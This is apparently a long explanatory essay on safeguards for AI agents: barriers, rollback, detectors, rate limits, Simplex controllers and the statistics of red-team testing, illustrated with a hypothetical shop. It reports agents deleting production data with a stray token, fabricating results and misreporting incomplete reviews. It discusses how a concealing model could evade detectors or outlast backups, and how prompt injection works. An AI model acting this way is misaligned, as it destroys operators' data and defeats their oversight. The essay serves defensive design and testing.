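The shop's owner can stop using a model at any time, and a provider can withdraw one from all its customers. It is less clear who inside the provider makes that decision. Carlucci and colleagues combined the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other public documents and regulations into a description of a generic developer, and looked for the person or body responsible for each decision. They found a named authority for allowing a temporary deployment before an audit, but none for pausing or restricting a model, although the documents included that power.

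This finding covers only public documents, and companies may well have assigned the role internally. Somebody at OpenAI evidently had the authority to roll back GPT-4o, but outsiders cannot check who that person is or whether they can roll back a popular model that others want to keep running.

Governments can also intervene. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the US order against Anthropic came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order used export controls, which limit what foreigners may receive, so its terms concerned users' nationality rather than the fault in the safeguards. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but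 wants a transparent process set out in statute. It argues that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard.

Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the measures that make a high-risk system robust may include backup or fail-safe plans. Article 20 requires a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the shop's coding agent would normally fall outside both articles. Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

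Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 or later, so providers have to check the current timetable to see whether Articles 15 and 20 apply to them yet.

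## Which failures does each kind of mechanism handle?

Withdrawing a model can remove a fault in its weights, but it cannot retrieve a password that the model has already leaked, and it would be an excessive response to one mistyped order number. A confining mechanism works only if its designer foresaw the harm well enough to block it. A restorative mechanism can also deal with harm that nobody foresaw, but something has to detect the harm while it is still reversible. The table applies these requirements to eight failures that the shop's agent might have:

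| Failure | What the designer of a barrier must foresee | What a detector must notice | Is the harm reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Which actions could do damage | The bad output or its result | Usually, inside the recovery boundary |
| Persistent misjudgment | Which actions could do damage | The false belief or bad plan, as well as the damage | Often, but it recurs unless the plan changes |
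| Malicious instructions in content | Which sources are untrusted, and what they must not trigger | An action that nobody requested | Depends on the action |
| Gradual drift | The rules that must hold throughout | A departure from the right baseline | The context is, but some actions taken meanwhile are not |
| Corrupted memory | What may write to the memory | A false entry and everything derived from it | Yes, with a clean copy or a record of sources |
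| Harmful act within permissions | The specific harm | The harmful result | Often, until somebody acts on it |
| Disclosure of a secret | Where the secrets are, and every way out | The disclosure, which is too late to prevent it | No |
| Deliberate misconduct | Every path to the harm | Conduct that the model may hide | Depends partly on how long it stays hidden |

### Random slips and persistent misjudgments

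Suppose the agent has to cancel order 1182 but writes 1128, a slip it makes once in a thousand times. If the harness detects the error, restores the order and lets the agent try again, the second attempt will almost certainly be right. But if the agent deletes orders because it wrongly treats every order with no shipping charge as a test order, it will probably delete the same ones again after a rollback.

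Software engineers have long made the same distinction. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) analysed failures of fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem. A transient fault, which Gray called a Heisenbug, usually disappears when the program restarts and repeats the operation, while a persistent fault, or Bohrbug, comes back.

A restart clears the program's working state and changes incidental conditions, such as timing and free memory, but leaves the code and the input unchanged. If a program crashed because two processes accessed the same record at the same moment, they probably won't do so again after a restart. But if the code divides by zero whenever a shopping basket is empty, it will fail on the same empty basket after every restart.

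Gray expected most faults in mature software to be transient, because testing and months of use remove the bugs that cause a failure every time. The evidence was error logs from several dozen systems. When a process in the spooler, the software that queues print jobs, detected a fault and stopped, a partner process repeated the operation. Only one of the 132 software faults recurred.

Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Whither Generic Recovery from Application Faults?*, found nearly the opposite in the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database. Between 72% and 87% of the faults did not depend on the operating environment, so a restart would not cure them. The two results may well be compatible. Gray counted failures of one well-tested program in use, while Chandra and Chen worked from bug reports, and people are more likely to report a bug they can reproduce.

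Agents have both transient and persistent faults. Random sampling makes some mistakes transient, even when the input is identical. But resampling doesn't change the instructions, context or weights, so mistakes that follow from them persist. This is why resampling works well only when unsafe outputs are rare.

A restart also needs a trigger. Gray's design relied on *fail-fast* components, which either work correctly or signal a fault and stop. But agents' tools often return bad data without signaling an error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four models on 30 tasks with planned tool faults, for a total of 2,100 runs. Some faults, such as a locked database, cleared on half of the retries, and others never cleared.

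The most dangerous fault was a tool returning only part of the data as if the call had succeeded. Agents then stated a wrong answer as fact in 38% of runs, compared with 15% when the system denied access to a file and 6% when the database was locked. In one example, an agent added up half the rows of a table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The test did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may do better, but even DeepSeek-V4, the most accurate of the four models tested, invented answers in 27% of its runs with partial data.

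### What 95 failed runs contained

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on persistent faults in agents. They studied 95 failed runs from two public collections of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task. The tasks were mostly research questions, with some programming.

A separate instance of Claude, a language model, annotated each run. It read the whole record and filled in 38 fields, including the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against the error, what the agents did about it, and whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough.

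For 88 of the runs, people had already marked the step they considered decisive. Claude, which had not seen these marks, placed the origin of the fault within one step of the mark in 52 runs (59%). This is only a partial check, because the earliest fault and the decisive mistake can be different steps. No person checked the other fields, such as whether evidence went unused.

Faults entered early, typically 18% of the way through a run. In 42% of runs, the fault began when an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26%, it began when an agent made something up, such as a lookup result or a check it had never performed.

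The records of 68 runs (72%) contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of those runs (88%), no agent acted on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of the 60, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, usually with a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agents returned to the same loop.

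Restoring the agent's own state would have fixed 35 of the failed runs. In another 56, it would have replayed a faulty plan or policy, and in four, the error had spread to state that the agents shared. Most of the faults were therefore persistent, but their share in everyday work is probably lower, because a collection of failed runs leaves out every slip that an agent corrected in time.

Claude also judged which safeguards would have both observed the fault and reached the state it affected. Checkpoints met this standard in only one run, even though restoring the state would have been enough in 35, probably because checkpoints need a separate detector to observe faults. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored would have met the standard in 74% of runs, and checking the agents' beliefs against the environment would have met it in 43%.

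These figures are estimates of what might have worked, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the safeguards in place. They also looked only at failures, so they did not measure how often a judge that reacts to every contradiction would raise false alarms. It could raise many, because successful runs may contain contradictory evidence too.

In the shop, such a judge might detect that the agent's own query results included a column marked "free delivery week". The harness could then block the deletion, or undo it and add this fact to the agent's context. Undoing the deletion without adding the fact would leave the agent's plan unchanged.

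A barrier can also cause a failure. Wang and colleagues searched all 184 records in one of the collections and found 26 runs in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of them, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. If the harness had reported the block instead, the task would have been left unfinished, which is easier to notice than a made-up answer.

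### Faults that enter through what the agent reads

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or a product review. For example, a supplier's email might tell the agent to send the customer list to an outside address "for verification". Rolling the agent back does not delete the email from the inbox, so the agent may read and obey it again. Recovery works only if someone also finds the email and keeps it out of the agent's context.

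A barrier suits this failure better because its designer does not have to predict the attacker's wording. The designer decides which sources may not authorise an action and enforces that decision outside the model. Wang and colleagues describe CaMeL, which keeps control of the task separate from untrusted data and checks what each piece of data may be used for. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Its guarantee does not cover cases where one agent calls another as a tool, so a designer also has to foresee how agents will be combined.

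Drift is easier to correct at its source, because the harness controls the context and can restate a rule or start a new session. A check on tool calls can enforce a rule such as "no refund above £20" even after the agent has lost track of it. Catching emails that gradually become ruder instead requires a detector with a sensible baseline. Starting a new session does not undo rude emails that customers have already received.

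Corrupted memory can persist into a new session. Many agents keep notes between tasks, and these might include the false claim that refunds to regular customers need no approval. The agent may have misunderstood the owner, or an attacker may have planted the claim. A standard integrity check would not catch the error, because the stored text, though false, is exactly what the agent wrote.

Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, describe two conflicting conditions for recovery. Recovery has to save enough state that users do not notice the failure, but lose enough state to remove the fault. A checkpoint of the agent's memory easily meets the first condition but fails the second, because it preserves the false note along with the true ones.

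Generic methods such as checkpointing need no knowledge of the program they restore, as Chandra and Chen (2002) explain in *The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State*. Removing one false note requires more specific knowledge. Wang and colleagues propose that each entry record its source, the time of the observation and the conclusions that depend on it. If the owner finds the false note about refunds, the harness can use these records to find the refund policy that the agent drafted from it.

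Such errors spread in 74 of the 95 failed runs, where agents kept a false belief or other bad state and used it again. The owner can limit this in advance by controlling what may write to the memory, for instance by storing approval rules in a file that the agent can read but not change. This protects the rules but not the agent's ordinary notes, which it must be able to write.

### Harm within permissions: the PocketOS deletion

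An agent can do harm with actions its permissions allow. Wang and colleagues retell a case from a simulated software company, where an agent with an administrator account had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. Administrators may rename accounts, so no permission check would have stopped this. Restoring the agent's own state would have left the account with the wrong name.

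A designer is unlikely to foresee that particular mistake, so safety depends more on recovery. A detector that looks at results is more likely to catch it, for instance by noticing two users with the same name. The harm is also often reversible at first. Fortune (2026) describes how Claude Code deleted the engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website and a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had made the live system look like duplicates to clean up. Grigorev eventually restored the data with help from Amazon Web Services support staff.

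Recovery is harder when the same permissions cover the data and its backups, as they did at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

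To do this, the agent used an access token that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The volume held the live database, and a single request deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, but nothing enforced that rule.

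PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. Crane restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to collect cars. Some newer clients were no longer in the database, but the payment system was still billing them.

The data was recovered. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed the recovery on the Monday. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account that it also keeps separate off-site backups for disasters and got all the data back.

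Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the option was not obvious when creating one. On either account, the token had far more power than its purpose required.

Abdelwahab also shows that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and now delays the deletion of backups as well.

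In convergence terms, the nine-second deletion took PocketOS out of *R*, the set of states from which it could fully recover by itself. It could still recover with Railway's help, but that took days. Gray recommended storing copies on media that fail independently, such as a disk and a tape. Two copies on separate disks are not independent if an agent can delete both with one token. The shop's owner should therefore keep at least one backup that no credential available to the agent can delete or overwrite.

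### Disclosure of a secret

Restoring a system from a backup cannot help with a leaked secret, because someone else now knows it. A detector that finds the leak an hour later can only limit further damage.

Protecting secrets therefore depends almost entirely on prevention, and the designer of the preventive mechanism must know where the secrets are. At PocketOS, nobody had realised that the token in the unrelated file was dangerous. The designer must also consider every route by which information can leave the system, including permitted ones such as replies to customers. A proxy can keep a payment key out of the agent's reach, but not an address that the agent needs to send a parcel.

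### Misconduct that the model conceals

The failures so far do not require any intention to deceive. If the model instead pursues an aim its owner would reject and hides what it does, recovery has a particular weakness because it starts only when something detects the misconduct, which the model can try to prevent.

A detector's average miss rate is a poor guide to how well it will work against a model that knows what it misses. Suppose a detector misses 17% of harmful actions, all of them changes made through database migrations. It will catch 83% of the harmful mistakes if an agent makes every kind at random, but a model that has worked out the pattern can avoid detection by using migrations every time.

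The model can also wait until no clean backup remains. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and the model hides a change in the checkout code for 31, every remaining backup contains the change. Even after a successful rollback, the same model may try again another way, so the owner would probably have to stop using that version.

A barrier does not depend on detection. If the agent's database account cannot delete orders, an attempted deletion fails even if the agent disguises it as maintenance. The owner can also test the account before the agent runs, without judging the model's intentions. Filters on actions, however, contain a detector that the model may be able to mislead.

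But the barrier must have no gaps. In *Governed MCP*, the system controlled 43 of 59 paths for tool calls. If accidents were equally likely on every path, that coverage would stop 73% of them. A model that searches for a way through needs only one of the other 16 paths. Partial coverage therefore protects much less against deliberate misconduct than against accidents, and a single forgotten token can be enough to get around it.

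A reasonable argument for keeping detection is that a model can mislead only those detectors whose evidence it can influence. If the agent sends refunds to an accomplice, the payment provider's ledger will show them no matter how the agent describes its work. Comparing that ledger with the shop's records can therefore expose the theft without any insight into the model's reasoning.

A result cited by Wang and colleagues supports this. In a study of automated monitors that approve payments, every reliable way of fooling them relied on a source of evidence that the monitors shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%. Adding more monitors that read the agent's own report would therefore achieve little.

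An agent's report can also be wrong without any plan to deceive. Wang and colleagues cite another test in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose that they had skipped files. An owner who relies on such reports would miss these failures as well as deliberate deception.

Some misconduct leaves no trace in an independent record. For example, an agent could write code with a subtle security weakness, or deliberately do poor work on a task it was expected to find difficult. Counts of detected misconduct are therefore minimums, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the results of its cheating monitor as such. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how effective oversight is likely to remain as models become more capable.

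Barriers cannot fill that gap when the misconduct uses permitted actions. If the shop's agent may choose which products to promote, it could favour one supplier for months without breaking a rule. The owner can prevent this by having a person make that choice, but the agent is then less useful. Otherwise the owner has to look for signs of favouritism in the results, for example by comparing each supplier's share of promotions with its sales and prices, though a small enough bias will look like chance.

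## How do barriers and recovery work together?

Some of the money may be gone by the time a detector flags a theft. A barrier can limit the harm the agent does before somebody responds, but only if it holds long enough.

### The time condition

In 1999 the security writer Winn Schwartau proposed a rule for this, known as *time-based security*. A barrier is strong enough if:

*protection time* > *detection time* + *response time*

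Protection time is how long the barrier holds. In Schwartau's example, a thief with a hammer breaks a jewellery shop's window instantly, so the protection time is zero. The alarm takes one second to detect the break-in and the police take about two minutes to arrive, which gives the thief 121 seconds. Glass that withstood three minutes of hammering would hold until the police arrived. Schwartau recommends assuming zero protection for computer networks, because nobody knows how long a firewall will hold against a new attack.

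An agent can take many actions before a person stops it. Suppose the shop's agent takes one action every two seconds, and a person reviews its work after 30 minutes, the delay that Carlucci and colleagues found in published accounts. The agent will take 900 actions before the first alarm. The real number can be much higher, because the 30 minutes start only when a session ends. An agent that goes wrong at the start of a two-hour session takes 3,600 actions before the 30 minutes begin. If the owner needs ten minutes to stop it after the alarm, it can take another 300.

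When an agent outruns its oversight, Carlucci and colleagues want the system to slow it down or hold back its outputs. Suppose a fault makes the shop's agent issue a wrong £40 refund every two seconds. The table shows what leaves the shop's account in the first 30 minutes:

| Limit | Refunds paid | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | £36,000 |
| At most £5 per refund | 900 | £4,500 |
| One refund every five minutes | 6 | £240 |
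| Both of these | 6 | £30 |
| Each refund waits 45 minutes | 0 | £0 |

A rate limit gives a detector time to work. Cyber Defense Magazine suggests the same approach for ordinary networks, where limited bandwidth slows data theft. But a rate limit does not help if a single action can do all the damage, as happened at PocketOS, so the agent also needs narrower permissions.

The 45-minute wait is a form of delayed commitment. The owner knows exactly how much protection time it provides, unlike the strength of a firewall. It also leaves 15 minutes to respond to the alarm. If the owner is asleep, the refunds will still go out unless the harness holds them until a review is complete. The condition also assumes that the detector raises an alarm, because no fixed delay is long enough if it misses the fault.

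### Keeping mistakes recoverable

A barrier on its own has to keep the system in the safe states, *S*. If there is also a working recovery mechanism, the barrier only has to keep the system in *R*, the wider set of states from which recovery is possible.

In the case of the 4,000 orders, the owner could let the agent delete orders but not access the backups. The agent could then finish the clean-up, and the owner could restore any order it deleted by mistake. Emails and card payments would still need a strict barrier.

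*R* can also shrink as the system changes. One hazard that Carlucci and colleagues list is dependencies that prevent a safe rollback. For example, the agent might move customers' addresses to a new table, and the courier's software might start reading them from there. Restoring the old database would then stop deliveries. Under Carlucci and colleagues' constraints, the agent must not continue safety-relevant work until rollback is possible again.

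### Protecting the recovery mechanism

The agent must not be able to damage its own recovery mechanism. The shop's agent maintains the code repository, so if the restore script is in that repository, the agent could break it during a routine tidy-up. The owner should keep the script, like the backups, on a separate machine with credentials the agent cannot use. The logs should go to a service that accepts new entries but no edits. They also have to be outside the recovery boundary, or a rollback will erase the record of what went wrong.

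Carlucci and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can inspect the code of their safeguards and might try to modify it. They also warn about stop controls that rely on the agent's process to shut itself down, because an unresponsive process can delay the shutdown indefinitely.

Nuclear engineers follow a strict version of the same principle. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian regulations require a nuclear plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems.

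### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers combine barriers and recovery in the *Simplex architecture*, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. A complex controller does the normal work and performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. Engineers therefore keep a simple, verified controller in reserve. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the complex one might lead to danger. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the module can also switch back once the system is safe and stable.

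The module has to switch before the system breaks a safety rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. They call a state safe only if the available controls can keep the system within the rules from then on.

Suppose a car is moving towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car covers one metre between checks, so the module must brake once the car is within 11 metres of the wall. The extra metre is a margin that expresses the time condition as a distance. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls this a common technique. The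 designer shrinks the set of recoverable states by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the main controller was a human. A student pilot passed out during a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

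A Simplex design does not depend on understanding the complex controller. *S3A* (2012) notes that the safety guarantee holds even if malware infects that controller, as long as the safety controller and the decision module stay correct. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) says that both must also run in every control cycle. If the shop's decision module shared a machine with the agent, the agent could use up the memory and stop the module from running.

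The shop could use a small Simplex design for its prices. A simple program would publish the agent's price list only if every price was within 30% of the price on the last list the owner approved. Otherwise, it would keep showing the approved list. This would block the £4 lamp price. But most of the agent's work has no such simple fallback, and nobody has equations for how close the shop is to a state it cannot recover from.

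In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance. Their design checks the controller's commands while the system runs, so the backup can be a neural network. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

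### A guardrail that learns to recover

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply this approach to language-model agents. Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns from simulated outcomes both when to intervene and what to do instead. It estimates a value for each situation:

*value* = the largest *minimum future margin* that any strategy can achieve

The margin is the distance from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the value is negative, no strategy can avoid failure. Before each action, ReGuard's monitor estimates what the value would be afterwards. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes its own action.

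One test of ReGuard shows why looking ahead matters. A shopping agent had a budget of $50 and a cart of seven items worth $469.89, and it could remove only five items before checkout. An unprotected Llama model first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. After that it could no longer meet the budget, because two items would remain at checkout and the two cheapest left cost $50.99 together. It finished at $118.98. ReGuard removed a different set and finished at $40.94. ReGuard and GPT-4o each met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, while the unprotected Llama models did so for four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods reliably.

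In the larger driving test, a model read a text description of a car's position and the obstacles, then chose how to steer. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a guardrail that received the exact positions. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached it safely in 39.5%, though newer models may do better. ReGuard's monitor overestimated how often the car could recover, and identified only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard's own recovery policy could not save the car.

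Pandya and colleagues also combined a recovery policy with a separately trained monitor. The policy had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it did all the driving. The monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. Together they did little better than the unprotected agents, because the monitor intervened too late for the policy to steer away.

In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, they rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver more than its ability to choose the right action.

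Training requires a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that reliably reports unsafe outcomes. The shop's owner could easily simulate a budget, but not a customer's reaction to a misleading email.

### Rollback followed by reduced privileges

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, combine barriers and rollback to defend agents against attackers. Their system, SafeHarness, works in five steps:

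1. It removes hidden characters and suspected attack instructions from what the agent reads.
2. It sorts tools into five risk tiers (read-only, write, execute, network and destructive) and blocks calls above the current ceiling.
3. It gives each remaining call a risk score from 0 to 1. Calls below 0.3 run, and calls at 0.7 or above do not. A judge model reviews the rest, and if it is uncertain, a further check asks whether the user's intent or an injected instruction caused the call.
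4. If the answer is an injection, SafeHarness blocks the call, restores the latest checkpoint and lowers the ceiling by one tier. It saves a checkpoint every three steps, including the agent's files and memory.
5. After five safe actions in a row, it raises the ceiling by one tier.

A lower ceiling leaves an agent with fewer tools if it obeys the same malicious email again after a rollback. But the order of the tiers matters, because the first reduction removes destructive tools and leaves network tools. An agent that an attacker tricked into emailing the customer list could therefore try again.

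Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky tasks for agents. They ran each task without an attack and under five kinds of attack, using three harness designs. These are the combined results for DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode:

| Harness | Unsafe, no defence | Unsafe, safety prompt only | Unsafe, SafeHarness | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SafeHarness |
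|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 51.2% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| Agent with a critic | 45.0% | 31.9% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| Agent with a memory of skills | 62.0% | 54.2% | 39.2% | 95.3% | 95.1% |

SafeHarness reduced the share of successful attacks on the single agent from 49.2% to 26.4%, but more than a quarter of runs were still unsafe with every agent design. When attackers planted false conversation history in the agent with a memory of skills, 56.0% of runs were unsafe with SafeHarness, compared with 71.8% without it. A written safety policy in the prompt, with no other defence, achieved between a third and 70% of SafeHarness's improvement.

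Lin and colleagues did not test SafeHarness without its rollback, so their results do not show how much recovery contributed. The tools were also simulated. Rollback probably misses some damage, because SafeHarness always returns to the latest checkpoint, even if the attack began before it.

Privileges also return quickly. At one action every two seconds, five safe actions take ten seconds, so the agent could regain a tier long before a person reviewed the attack. A model that conceals its aims could behave well for five steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a slower process controlled by people. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after new kinds of failure, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

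### How the mechanisms interfere

Isolation can hide activity from detectors. Anthropic has documented this for one product, Claude Cowork, but that documentation does not measure how many attacks go unnoticed. Delayed commitment should have a similar effect, though this is an argument, not a test result. While a refund waits in the shop's outbox, it is not in the payment provider's ledger, so a detector that reads only the ledger will not raise an alarm until the money has gone. The detector needs to read the outbox too.

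Arguably, recovery can weaken barriers by making people less careful. After several successful rollbacks, the shop's owner might stop requiring approval for risky actions. If recovery repairs 95% of harmful actions but looser permissions lead to 20 times as many, the shop will suffer as much lasting harm as it did without recovery.

Carlucci and colleagues describe a broader version of this. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers face more and more code. The same pressures for speed affect every safeguard, so the safeguards can all weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues inferred this pattern from public documents and did not observe it in a company.

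Barriers and recovery can fail together if they share components. If a barrier stops 90% of harmful actions and recovery repairs 90% of the rest, only 1% cause lasting harm, provided the two fail independently. If both rely on the same classifier, recovery will miss whatever the barrier missed, and 10% will cause lasting harm. The study of payment monitors cited by Wang and colleagues measured a failure of this kind.

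SafeHarness's evaluation has a similar weakness, although nobody has measured its size. GPT-4o-mini both judged tool calls inside the harness and scored the final results, so an attack it did not detect could pass the barrier, trigger no rollback and count as safe. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may share blind spots, and added rule-based checks to reduce the problem.

Separate components still have to be coordinated, as the late alarms in Pandya and colleagues' driving test showed. The shop's owner could take the evidence for blocking a refund from the order records and the evidence for reversing it from the payment provider's ledger, but would still have to set the alarm according to how long a reversal takes.

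## How is a barrier tested?

Unlike the 45-minute hold on refunds, most barriers have no known strength, so somebody has to measure how well they work. A test has to establish four things:

- whether the barrier covers every route to the effect it should prevent
- how often it fails, in ordinary use and against somebody who wants it to fail
- how much legitimate work it blocks
- how much damage an agent can do without crossing it

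### Trying every route

A coverage test starts from a harmful effect and tries the possible routes to it. Suppose the owner wants to know whether the agent can destroy orders. The possible routes include those already mentioned, such as a migration or the administration page, and restoring an old backup, which could erase newer orders. On a copy of the shop with the same accounts and settings, the owner tells the agent to try each route, then counts the orders. Checking the barrier's log is not enough, because it records only the requests that reached the barrier. If a migration bypassed the barrier and deleted 4,000 orders, the log would not show it.

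One attempt per route is nearly enough to test a hard limit. The database rejects the thousandth delete command for the same reason as the first, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the list of routes is complete. A filter or a human reviewer may block one command and pass a similar one, so each route needs many trials.

A good test result against one route of attack is weak evidence of how a barrier will perform against another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processes. The two sets of attacks also differed in other ways, so the route may not explain the whole gap. Even so, someone whose agent reads customers' emails would be badly misled by the chat figure alone.

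### What a clean record proves

Suppose a filter blocks all of 300 test attacks. Its true miss rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 300 clean trials therefore support only the claim that the miss rate is below 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered.

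If the shop's agent attempts ten damaging calls a month, a filter that misses 1% of them lets through about one a year. The owner might accept one wrong price a year but not one deleted backup. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 trials without a miss. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) audited eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

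An attack success rate of 0% should be reported with the number of tests behind it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model's browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence.

Test trials are often not independent. If a filter recognises the word "delete", 300 rewordings of one deletion command provide little more evidence than a single trial. Harder trials can also provide more evidence than additional ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack that would beat a weak barrier 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. If the attack is tried once and fails, that result is nine times as likely with the good barrier as with the weak one. With prompts that succeed once in 1,000 tries against the weak barrier and once in 2,000 against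 the good one, it would take about 4,400 failures in a row to provide the same evidence.

Some breaches need several steps, such as finding a credential, reaching the backup server, logging in and deleting the backups. Testers can start the agent at each step in turn. If it never succeeds, the strength of that evidence against a full breach depends on how much progress the agent loses when a step fails. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of success at each step and makes 100 attempts in total, each at a single step. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of completing all four steps is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about 1.8%.

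In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts an agent could be allowed after ten failed trials at each of four steps. To keep the risk of a complete breach below 1%, with 97.5% confidence, the limit is 169 attempts if failures erase the agent's progress, but only 10 if they do not. The same test results therefore justify allowing many more attempts if the sandbox rebuilds itself after each failure. The calculation assumes that no step is easier in real use than it was in the test.

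### Opponents who adapt

The 3/*n* bound applies to future attacks that resemble the test attacks, but an opponent can choose different ones. Suppose a filter misses one method of attack in every 1,000. A test of 300 randomly chosen methods has a 74% chance of finding no misses, and the resulting 1% bound would be correct for further random methods. But an opponent who discovers a missed method can keep using it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can rule out an opponent who behaves normally until the test is over.

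Tests with repeated, adaptive attempts come closer to real attacks, because the attacker can use what earlier attempts revealed. Anthropic gives figures for Claude Opus 4.7 from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. They concern the model's own resistance to prompt injection, which can fail unpredictably, as a filter can. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the figure after 100 would be:

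1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

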